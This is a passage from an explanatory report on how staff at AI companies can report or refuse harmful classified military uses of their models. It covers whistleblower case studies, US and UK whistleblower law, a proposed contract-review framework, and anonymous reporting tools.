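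### What 30 whistleblowers knew

Real whistleblowers risk far more than a few dollars. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common, with six cases. Beri and Baker consulted interviews, news reports and other sources for each case, and they give a range where they could not establish a fact for every person.

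| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, often among others | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Made their first report inside the organization | 50% |
| Made their final report to an outsider | At least 83% |

The first row suggests that people rarely blow the whistle on a harm they can only partly see. But knowing the "general scope and nature" of wrongdoing is a fairly loose standard. A person who knew that a company was committing mass fraud, but not the amounts, could meet it. One of the 30 was Thomas Tamm, who knew that the secret surveillance program existed but not how it worked.

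The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show whether people who know the full scope of wrongdoing are more likely to report it. Suppose nine of an organization's ten whistleblowers knew the scope. If 20 employees knew the scope and 2,000 had seen only fragments, 45% of those who knew it would have spoken up, compared with 0.05% of the others. If 2,000 knew the scope and 20 had seen only fragments, 0.45% of those who knew it would have spoken up, compared with 5% of the others.

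A compartmentalized program is more like the organization with 20 informed people, so knowledge probably makes speaking up more likely there. The 30 cases can't show how much more likely, or how many people said nothing because they had seen too little. They also don't show that knowledge always comes before conscience. Some people notice something odd, feel uneasy and then investigate. Mark Klein, for example, collected wiring diagrams after finding AT&T's splitters. Such people may have been acting on their conscience for months before they go public, and what they know by then is partly a result of that.

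Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful reports. Someone who raised a vague suspicion, was told not to worry and went back to work would not be on their lists. Secrecy makes that outcome more likely, because a manager can dismiss the concerns of an employee who has only a fragment of the evidence. Both lists also overrepresent famous cases, and a dramatic punishment may help make a case famous, so retaliation could be less common among whistleblowers in general than on these lists.

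The high share of whistleblowers with moral motives also calls for caution, because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing different people's accounts. At least a third of the whistleblowers also had a grudge. Colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong moral views but expected nothing to happen if they reported. In at least 40% of the cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report.

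Half the whistleblowers first reported inside the organization, but most eventually reported outside it, as William Binney and Thomas Drake did at the NSA. This suggests that many employees will try an internal channel before they approach a regulator or a journalist.

The Google employees who signed the 2026 letter would not appear in a sample like this, because they had no wrongdoing to report. Unlike the many participants in Dana's experiment who treated ignorance as an excuse, the signers treated it as a reason to refuse. Their letter shows that a hidden harm can trouble the conscience of at least several hundred people when they know roughly what kind of work the customer does. It does not show how their colleagues felt. Some may have trusted the contract, while others may have feared retaliation or preferred not to think about it.

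Signing a letter is also a smaller step than reporting a crime. The signers could act together because they had all read the same news about the negotiations. Once Gemini was running on a closed network, no such news would reach them all if the military misused it. A cleared engineer might see the misuse, but would have to decide whether to object when few colleagues, or perhaps none, knew the facts.

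## What the law protects when the work is classified

Under American law, what the employer and the government can do to an engineer who objects alone depends on which agency the work is for, what the complaint is about and who hears it. Three hypothetical employees illustrate this. All work for a company that supplies a language model to the Pentagon's classified networks. Anna trains the model in San Francisco and has no security clearance. Ben has a clearance and helps officers use the model at a military headquarters. Clare does research for the company in London.

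### Anna, the uncleared researcher

Anna can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, but she can test it. Suppose she finds that it often labels hospitals as warehouses, and that her managers left this out of a safety report the contract requires. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects any employee of a defense contractor, with or without a security clearance, who discloses what they reasonably believe is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross mismanagement of the contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Anna would probably have a good case under at least one of them.

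She has this protection only if she tells someone on the law's list. The list includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, the courts, and managers whose job is to deal with misconduct. It does not include journalists. The company might also sue her for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives her immunity if she reveals them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover telling a journalist.

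If the company fires Anna for her report, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or has some other basic defect. The inspector general normally has 180 days to report, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to give Anna her job back and cover her lost pay and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. The company cannot make her sign these rights away.

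California added a law aimed at AI companies, SB 53, three months after *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described whistleblower protection as a key instrument for making the industry more transparent. Since January 2026, the law has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

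SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anna might qualify because she tests the model for dangerous errors, but an engineer on the next team who noticed the same problem might not. An older California law protects all employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager, or who refuse to take part in a violation.

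New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing labor law. That law protects people who report or refuse to join in activity they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or failures to respond to serious dangers. It would help most in states with weaker laws than California's.

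### Ben, the cleared engineer

Ben can see what officers ask the model. Suppose he discovers that a unit is illegally using it to build profiles of Americans. If he works only for an ordinary military command, he has the same protection as Anna. But section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies. If Ben's company also has a contract with one, the section does not protect its employees when they disclose information that relates to an intelligence agency's activities or that they discovered while working for one. Building profiles of Americans could easily involve such an agency.

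A different law, section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*), protects contractors' staff in intelligence work. Congress extended protection to them in January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, had gone to the press more than four years earlier.

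Section 3234 covers roughly the same kinds of wrongdoing as section 4701, except that mismanagement doesn't have to be gross. Ben may report to his supervisors, the head of his company, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees. The list leaves out other members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the courts. The remedy is also weaker, because Congress left enforcement to the president and gave Ben no explicit right to sue.

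Ben might even be covered by neither law. Section 4701 excludes every part of the intelligence community, including the intelligence branches of the Army and Navy. Section 3234 covers six named agencies, among them the CIA and the NSA, plus any unit the president has designated as mainly an intelligence body. Ben could be left unprotected if his company works for a military intelligence branch without that designation. He should find out whether he is covered before he reports anything, but the contract he would need to check may itself be secret.

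Both laws allow him to complain to some of his company's managers, but only those with the necessary access may hear the classified details.

Suppose a commander then asks the company to remove Ben. Under either law, an official's request does not excuse retaliation unless it is an order that leaves the company no choice and the official has the authority to give it.

### The route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how to report secrets about intelligence work to Congress. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the current text. Ben would write to the Pentagon's inspector general or the intelligence community's, depending on the agency. Once he confirms that he wants to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible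 and then sends it to the head of the agency. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, so a credible complaint should reach them in about three weeks.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, Ben may contact the committees himself. He must first send the agency head a statement of his complaint and follow the agency's directions on how to do so securely. The agency he is accusing therefore normally learns of the complaint before Congress does. No court can review how the agency head or inspector general handles the complaint.

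In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern", the category the 1998 act covers. Congress has since given inspectors general more authority over whether a complaint qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. To help keep a complaint from disappearing, Ben may also tell the intelligence committees that he has filed one, and when, without revealing what is in it.

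### Losing a clearance

Even if the company treats Ben well, the government can take away his clearance. Section 3341 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to do this in retaliation for a lawful report, and it covers contractors' staff. Ben would have 90 days to appeal within the agency. If he won, the agency would have to restore his position as nearly as practicable and could pay him lost wages and up to $300,000 in damages.

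Ben's appeal would be hard to win. Even if he showed that his report had contributed to the decision, the agency could defeat the appeal by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. Those who decide the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security. His only further appeal is to the director of national intelligence. The agency can also suspend his clearance for up to a year while it investigates, and he cannot appeal the suspension.

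The law does not provide for court review of these clearance decisions, and the Supreme Court had already discouraged it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), it held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, because the executive branch decides whom to trust with secrets. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes how courts have since applied *Egan* to contractors' employees, including one who claimed retaliation under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

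This may also weaken Ben's protection against his company. If the government revokes his clearance, the company can dismiss him because he can no longer do the job. If he sues, the company can argue that the court would have to examine the government's decision, which *Egan* forbids. Anna has no clearance to lose, so her right to a jury trial is worth much more.

### Criminal penalties for telling the press

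If Ben gave up on these channels and went to a journalist, he could go to prison. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count. The act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and judges have generally stopped defendants from arguing that they had good motives.

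The case against Thomas Drake ended with a misdemeanor, but in 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale to 45 months in prison. Hale, a former Air Force analyst who had come to believe that American drone strikes were wrong, later worked for an intelligence contractor and gave a journalist secret documents about them.

The Espionage Act also applies to people without a clearance. If a colleague carelessly told Anna a secret, she could commit a crime by passing it to a reporter. Since December 2024, an uncleared person has had the safer option of taking classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general, which the law treats as an authorized disclosure if the person follows the applicable security procedures.

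### Inspectors general since 2025

An inspector general would investigate Anna's dismissal and judge whether Ben's complaint was credible, so both of them depend heavily on that official's independence. Ali and Stewart reported for Reuters that President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in 2025. The first group, dismissed in January, included the Pentagon's inspector general, according to *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025). In September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing eight of the inspectors general without proper notice to Congress, but the judge did not reinstate them.

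That autumn, Pete Hegseth told military leaders that complainers and ideologues had "weaponized" the inspector general process. He gave inspector general offices seven days to decide whether a complaint had "credible evidence" and told them to track people who complained repeatedly. The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reports that he also ended anonymous complaints. Some current and former officials agreed that people misuse the system to settle scores.

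The seven-day limit is a particular problem in compartmentalized work. An engineer who has seen only part of a program may have a well-founded suspicion but little evidence, and a week is not long to find someone with access to the rest. The loss of anonymity will also deter some people. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting for AI employees because of the risk of retaliation. Only 13% of their cases involved anonymous reporting, but their list of famous whistleblowers probably leaves out many who stayed anonymous.

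Hegseth's memo does not change section 4701, so the Pentagon's inspector general must still investigate when a contractor's employee alleges retaliation. The post has been permanently filled since December 22, 2025, when Platte Moring took office after Senate confirmation (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*, 2025). In March 2026 the office upheld a retaliation complaint involving the contractor Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, according to its *Press Releases*.

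Inspector general offices across the government are doing less. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that the average cabinet department's office had more than 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reported 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The president's proposed 2027 budget would give the offices an average of 12% less than in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026).

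These figures are averages across departments, so they don't show how the Pentagon's office would treat Ben. He has to decide whether to trust the office before he can find out, and he knows that the president dismissed its last permanent head. Someone with a complaint about a program the White House favors has good reason to hesitate.

### Clare, the researcher in London

Many Google DeepMind employees are in Clare's position, working in Britain on models that the company supplies to the American military. Clare probably can't rely on the American laws if a British subsidiary employs her. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or an attempt to conceal any of these. The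 wrongdoing can happen abroad and fall under another country's law. Clare could therefore report that the model's errors endangered civilians in a foreign war.

Clare would normally go to her employer, a lawyer or an official regulator. Unlike the American laws that cover Anna and Ben, the British act can also protect a disclosure to a journalist. For that protection, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have tried another route first or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. If the company dismissed her for a protected disclosure, an employment tribunal could award uncapped compensation, even if she had only just started the job. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away.

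Clare loses this protection if she commits a crime by making the disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, government contractors can be imprisoned for up to two years for damaging disclosures about defense, and the act contains no public interest defense. The Employment Rights Act also excludes people who work for Britain's intelligence services. If Clare moved to a classified British project, she would lose much of her freedom to approach the press.

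The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive would cover a colleague in Paris who reported breaches of EU law in certain fields. But it leaves national security to the member states, does not override their rules on classified information, and generally excludes reports about defense procurement. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, but excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The colleague would therefore have to rely mainly on French law.

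### What the companies promise

In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. That October it published its policy for raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy from the same month, Anthropic lets staff anonymously report company violations of the policy and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Google, in its code of conduct, tells employees to speak up if they see something they think isn't right.

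An employer can go further than the law and promise not to punish staff who object to lawful work. Anna would benefit most from such a promise, because she can object without revealing any secret. But the employer can usually rewrite its policies, and it can't promise Ben that the government will leave his clearance alone.

### Objecting to a lawful use

Now suppose the model works well, the contract permits the use, and government lawyers have correctly approved it, but Anna, Ben and Clare each still think the use is wrong. The wording of several of the laws excludes this kind of objection.

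| Law | Limit on what staff may report |
|---|---|
| Section 4701, for defense contractors | An abuse of authority must be arbitrary, and inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of the contract |
| The 1998 route to Congress | An urgent concern does not include "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk does not include one from "lawful activity of the federal government" |
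| Britain's Employment Rights Act | The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of the listed failures |

California's SB 53 has the most striking exclusion. If a model helped officers plan a lawful airstrike likely to kill 200 people, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk.

The categories for public danger may protect some employees, since a lawful activity can still be dangerous. Clare has the best chance, because the British act covers danger to "any individual" and does not require the danger to be illegal. In the United States, a court probably would not treat the intended effects of a lawful military operation as a danger to "public health or safety". An employee would have a stronger case when reporting a malfunction that might kill people the officers never meant to target.

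These limits have a reasonable purpose. Judges and inspectors general can decide whether a use broke the law, but they have no agreed standard for deciding whether a lawful war is immoral. A law that protected every policy disagreement would make it very hard to dismiss anyone who disliked the work. But the government is usually the first to judge what is lawful, as it was with the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The law still protects an employee who reasonably believes the government's lawyers are wrong, but that employee may not be allowed to read the lawyers' opinion.

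An American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. Grace Pierce, a doctor, resigned after refusing to continue developing a drug that contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court accepted that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a profession's code of ethics may sometimes express such a policy. But it held that personal morals were not enough, and ruled against her. AI researchers are in a weaker position than doctors because they have no licensing body with a code that employers must respect.

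Religious objectors have more protection. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, quit his job at a foundry after it transferred him to a department that made tank turrets. The state refused him unemployment benefits, but in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. Thomas had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, but not the turrets themselves, and the Court held that judges should not second-guess where he drew the line.

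The ruling gave him benefits but did not restore his job. American employers must also accommodate employees' religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Federal regulators treat some deeply held moral beliefs as religious for this purpose, and British equality law covers certain philosophical beliefs. A committed pacifist might therefore win a transfer away from military work. Someone who supports national defense but opposes a particular war, or objects to working without knowing what the customer does, would find it much harder to qualify.

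### Conscience clauses in medicine

Legislators can protect people who refuse lawful work, as they have in medicine. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 allows people with a conscientious objection to refuse to participate in an abortion, except when it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, Congress began passing the Church Amendments in 1973. Under these laws, hospitals and other bodies that receive certain federal funds may not punish staff who refuse to assist with abortion or sterilization because of religious beliefs or moral convictions. The objector does not have to show that the hospital did anything wrong.

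British judges have interpreted the protection narrowly. In 1988 they ruled against a doctor's secretary who had refused to type a letter referring a patient for an abortion. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff carrying out abortions, holding that the clause covers only hands-on participation. A similar rule for military AI might protect Ben if he entered the targeting requests himself, but it would not protect Anna, who trained the model months earlier and thousands of miles away.

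The case against extending conscience clauses to defense work begins with how that work differs from nursing. A nurse knows what a procedure is before deciding whether to assist. Anna's work, by contrast, contributes to every use of the model, so the company could not excuse her from the military uses without moving her to another project. Ben could refuse individual tasks, but he might not know what they were for.

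Armed forces also need to know that a system will have enough staff during an operation. The British exception for emergencies might solve this, but a commander could describe much of a war as an emergency. Conscience can also lead employees to oppose caution. An engineer might refuse to build a safeguard because they sincerely believe it would cost soldiers' lives.

Another objection is that the law does not give even conscripts this freedom. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit draft exemptions to people who oppose all war and exclude those who oppose only a particular war. It would be odd to give well-paid engineers, who can resign, a broader right than soldiers, who can't. But nurses can resign too, and legislators still decided that nurses should not have to choose between their job and taking part in what they regard as killing.

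On balance, the case against a conscience clause is convincing for someone in Ben's position during an operation, but much weaker for an engineer who asks for other work before starting a military project, since a large company can usually find a replacement.

Even a well-drafted clause might not work in classified settings. To use it, Ben would have to tell his superiors that he objects to the program, and they might then question whether he can keep its secrets. If the government revoked his clearance, *Egan* would make it very hard to prove that his refusal was the real reason.

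A conscience clause could also reduce resistance to harmful uses. Suppose 20 people know about a use and three object strongly enough to ask for a transfer. Once those three have left, only the 17 who were more willing to accept the use still see it.

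## Proposals that would let uncleared staff judge and refuse

An uncleared engineer who wants to refuse harmful classified work usually doesn't know what the customer does with the model, and the law rarely protects her if the use is lawful. Alex Turner tried to solve both problems in the proposal that Google's policy staff never evaluated in the spring of 2026. He later published a general version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, for any company that sells both AI and cloud services. The framework would have a few cleared colleagues examine the secret facts and tell everyone else only whether the company was keeping its own rules.

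### Two rules and three kinds of deployment

The framework has two rules for AI that a company supplies to military, intelligence, police and immigration agencies. The rule on the use of force requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgment about each attack if the AI helps to select the target. A system that recommends targets faster than people can evaluate them breaks this rule, even if an officer approves every target. Defenses against incoming missiles are exempt.

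The other rule bans untargeted profiling. An agency may not use the AI to draw up profiles or risk scores from bulk data, including data bought from commercial brokers, unless it already has specific reasons to investigate the people concerned. For citizens, permanent residents and anyone else on American soil, the agency also needs a judge's approval. Turner allows some exceptions abroad, mainly in war zones.

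Under Turner's proposal, the company would not accept "all lawful use" as sufficient. If a customer insisted on that wording, the company's top lawyer and its cleared reviewers would have to see the legal memos justifying the intended uses. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then check compliance. Turner doesn't explain how they would choose the auditor, or what would happen if they couldn't agree.

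What the customer may do with the model also depends on where it runs.

| Where the model runs | What the company keeps | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitoring, updates and the ability to suspend service | Any use that meets both rules |
| The customer's building, with a permanent link to the company | The same, plus access for cleared staff | Any use that meets both rules |
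| An air-gapped network | A license that expires after 12 months | Work unrelated to targeting or profiling, such as translation and maintenance |

On an air-gapped network, the company would give the customer a model built for one task, with other abilities removed. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore them. He only wants restoring them to be more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere.

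A reviewer can apply the air-gap restriction without learning any secrets, because running a general-purpose model on a disconnected network violates it regardless of what officers ask the model. The lack of knowledge that Google's employees complained about in April would therefore itself violate the restriction.

### The review body

Seven senior employees would review the contracts. At least four would come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers, and one would be an outside expert, such as a lawyer who knows the laws of war. The company's chief scientist would appoint them. Two or three would hold Top Secret clearances, but Turner wants the majority to be uncleared so that secrecy rules don't bind them.

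Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would need a review before signing. The reviewers would have ten business days, which they could extend by another ten. If they issued no finding by then, the company could sign.

For classified work, the cleared members would read the secret details and write an unclassified summary for the others, and all seven would deliberate on the finding. If the uncleared members doubted a summary, a majority of the body could have another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, write a second one.

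Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule a finding that a contract broke the rules, and would have to explain why in writing within 30 days. Each year the reviewers would tell all staff who work on the relevant AI how many findings the leaders had overruled, at what level, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. The report would not name the contracts or give anyone's reasons. The reviewers could veto only the removal of the tools that let the company monitor and suspend a deployment.

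### What an engineer would learn

Suppose Maya, who has no clearance, maintains software that sorts drone video for a military customer. A cleared reviewer discovers that officers have only a few seconds to judge each target the software suggests. The exact figure is secret, so the reviewer tells the body's other six members only that the officers have too little time to judge independently. The body finds the deployment non-compliant, but the chief executive decides to continue it.

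Maya asks for the deployment's status. Within ten business days she receives the reply "Non-compliant, leadership override". She also learns which rule was broken and that the chief executive decided to go ahead, but not why, what the mission is or how long the officers have. Her managers don't see the reply. The company can't require her to keep working on the deployment or penalize her for requesting reassignment.

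The other possible replies are that the deployment is compliant, needs modification, is under review, has not yet been reviewed, or falls outside the rules. If it has not been reviewed and might involve targeting or profiling, Maya's question starts a review.

Maya would have a reason to refuse without proving anything or breaking any secrecy rule. But she would have to trust the reviewers, and only people assigned to a deployment could ask about it. Anna, the researcher in San Francisco who trains the general model, contributes to every deployment but might not be assigned to any. She could report a suspicion and read the yearly count, but the framework gives her no clear right to refuse. Many signers of the Google letter were probably in her position.

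Maya also has to ask for the status, and the experiments on willful ignorance suggest that some people in her position would not. The company would therefore do better to automatically send it to everyone on a deployment, which would also avoid singling out those who ask.

### Could the government classify the reply?

Turner argues that the reply is the company's own judgment about its own product, so the government has no authority to classify it. The 2009 executive order on classification partly supports him, since it covers only information the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. But under the same order, a new document that paraphrases a secret is also classified, whoever writes it. If the military's use of Maya's software for targeting is secret, a reply from her that names the rule on the use of force would reveal it. Leaving out the rule's name would reduce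 the risk, but Maya would then know less about what she was refusing.

Turner expects such disputes. If officials told a cleared reviewer to keep a finding secret, the company would pay for an outside lawyer, and the reviewer could stay silent only if that lawyer confirmed that disclosure carried a credible legal risk. A cautious lawyer would often confirm this, because the reviewer could face prison for disclosing the finding. Maya's deployment might then remain "under review" indefinitely, since the framework has no reply for a finding that officials have blocked. The yearly report would at least count the cases where secrecy had limited the reviewers.

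Officials could avoid the argument by not giving the reviewers access to the program. Turner thinks the company should not sign in that case.

### Who would accept the terms?

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. They require it to show legal memos to a supplier, but after 2001 the White House would not show the NSA's own inspector general the legal opinion behind the surveillance program. The company would also keep the ability to suspend service within 72 hours, though it could restrict particular functions instead if a sudden suspension would endanger personnel. This alternative is unlikely to satisfy a department that wants its suppliers to have no veto.

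The law seems to leave room for such terms. Much of the reporting suggests that the recent deals are "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Lawfare explains that these agreements contain only the safeguards the two sides negotiate. The obstacle is bargaining power. Turner replies that Google could have walked away, and that it might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. The framework doesn't create that coalition, and without one the Pentagon can buy from a company that has no reviewers.

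A company could still adopt much of the framework without asking the Pentagon. Uncleared reviewers could read a contract, find that it put a general-purpose model on an air-gapped network, and record a breach. If the chief executive overrode them, engineers on that deployment could decline the work.

### Does advice without a veto change decisions?

Turner says the framework adds friction and does not prevent unethical deals. Google's record suggests that reviewers who can be overruled still have some influence if managers can't avoid them. An ethics review preceded the company's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest, but managers discussed the privacy report on Dragonfly at a meeting the reviewers didn't know about. Turner's procedure would make it harder to exclude reviewers in this way, because the riskiest contracts would have to wait for them and only two people could overrule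 them.

The yearly count is a weaker form of pressure. Employees who read that leaders overrode four of 60 findings can't tell whether those four concerned a minor tool or a system for choosing whom to kill. They might also get used to the number. But thousands of people could see it at the same time and discuss it freely, whereas a cleared engineer who learns of a misuse may have nobody to discuss it with.

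Turner also argues that review is in the company's own interest. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. He acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a similar basis, but thinks a record of careful review would help a supplier defend itself. He would have a company lawyer attend the reviewers' meetings, which he says would prevent plaintiffs from obtaining the findings.

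This last claim is overstated, because a lawyer's presence doesn't by itself make a discussion privileged. Courts also often refuse to let a company disclose the helpful parts of a record and withhold the rest. If a plaintiff obtained the findings, an override would be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem. That risk makes the framework harder to sell to executives, but gives them a reason to hesitate before overriding.

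### If the chief scientist is unwilling

Turner's plan assumes that the chief scientist will be reasonable long enough to appoint the reviewers, and it has no remedy if no one is ever appointed. Jeff Dean, who held that post at Google, did not take up the plan. He left in August 2026 to form a startup with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

The proposal offers more protection once the reviewers are in place. If the chief scientist leaves, the reviewers' chair takes over the power to appoint members, so a body that Google had set up in the spring could have survived Dean's departure. Leaders who want to weaken or dissolve the body must give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. A hostile chief scientist who stays is a bigger danger, because they could fill the seats with agreeable colleagues or remove a member by giving the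 reviewers a written explanation. Letting employees elect some of the members would reduce this risk, and the union that DeepMind's British staff are trying to form could bargain for those elections.

Demis Hassabis, who was Google DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed the agreement, says in a book Turner quotes that a board of this kind would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure, has shares and friendships at stake, and has no duty to report to staff. This is a good reason to prefer a board to relying on one executive, but it doesn't show that the board would do the right thing.

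### Refusing all classified work

Turner signed the April letter because he thought refusing all classified work was better than setting no limits. A complete refusal is far simpler than his framework because it needs no clearances or reviewers, and any employee can learn from a news report whether the company has broken it.

The company would give up harmless work, such as the translation that Turner would allow even on an air-gapped network. It could still contribute to harm on unclassified networks. Google said that Project Maven used unclassified data, so this rule would not have stopped the project that led to the 2018 protests. A complete refusal sets a clear standard that employees can apply without seeing secret uses. But it doesn't give them the leverage to get the rule adopted, and it doesn't protect them while they ask for it.

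### Advice from independent experts

An employee who sees something worrying may not know whether it is serious. Asking a manager can be risky, and a company's own reporting route may not be independent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

Third Opinion is a free service for people in this position. Karl Koch's organization OAISIS launched it in December 2024, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch also founded, now offers it. The employee submits a question through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the employee and AIWI's staff choose suitable independent experts together, and the staff then run an anonymous exchange of questions and answers. OAISIS (2024) said at the launch that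 the questions can concern anything from technical safety to lobbying.

Employees who use Third Opinion must not reveal confidential information. *Launching Third Opinion* explains that the service only helps people assess whether a concern is well founded and is not a whistleblowing service. If employees decide to go further, AIWI can help them find a lawyer and funding.

Maya could ask Third Opinion's experts how long a person needs to judge a target from drone video. They could tell her that a few seconds is far too short, but she still wouldn't know how long the officers actually have. A cleared engineer who knew the figure couldn't include it in the question, and even a general question might hint at something secret. Third Opinion gives employees a standard to judge by and, because it is anonymous, some protection. But it can't show them how a classified system is used, and its experts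 have no power over the company.

Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets insiders deposit information and get help without becoming full whistleblowers, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That could help with company secrets, but depositing classified information there could be a crime.

### Reports that an employer can't trace

Anonymity protects people poorly in a small compartment. If five employees know about a problem and an auditor suddenly arrives, their manager has only five suspects, even if the auditor never reveals a name. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes making the auditor's choices partly random, so that an audit is only weak evidence that anyone reported.

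The auditor keeps a count of the reports about each company or team. In every round it adds random noise to each count, audits the target with the highest total, and resets that target's count to zero. A team with no reports will sometimes have the highest total, so a manager can't tell whether a report or the noise caused the audit.

The strength of the protection depends on a number called δ (delta), which is the most that adding or removing one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. Suppose δ is 0.10 and a manager thinks there is an even chance that a particular employee filed a report. Seeing every audit would raise the manager's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%, even if the manager knew about every other report. The protection weakens when the same person files more reports, and for three reports the limit rises to 65%.

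A simpler method is to follow the reports in some rounds and pick a target at random in the others. Richter and Kusner prove that, for the same protection, this is never much better than picking at random every time. With 50 targets and δ at 0.10, it would pick the most-reported target at most 12% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Their own method does better as reports accumulate, because a large lead in reports can outweigh the noise.

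But secret programs may never produce a large lead in reports. In one of the paper's test settings, with δ at 0.10 and 100 rounds since the last audit, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about ten reports. If one of two teams had three reports and the other had none, the auditor would choose the right team only about 58% of the time. With a lead of 20 reports, that would rise to about 92%. A compartment of five people is unlikely to generate 20 reports, so the method would hide whistleblowers well, but the auditor would often choose the wrong team.

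The method gives employees a way to report and unusually strong protection, but any leverage comes from the auditor's powers. Employees must trust the auditor with their reports, and for classified work the auditor would need access to the program. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits to test the method on. They also warn that it can't protect someone whose employer finds out who reported in another way, such as from access logs or because the auditor asks about one narrow issue.

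### Legislators and inspectors

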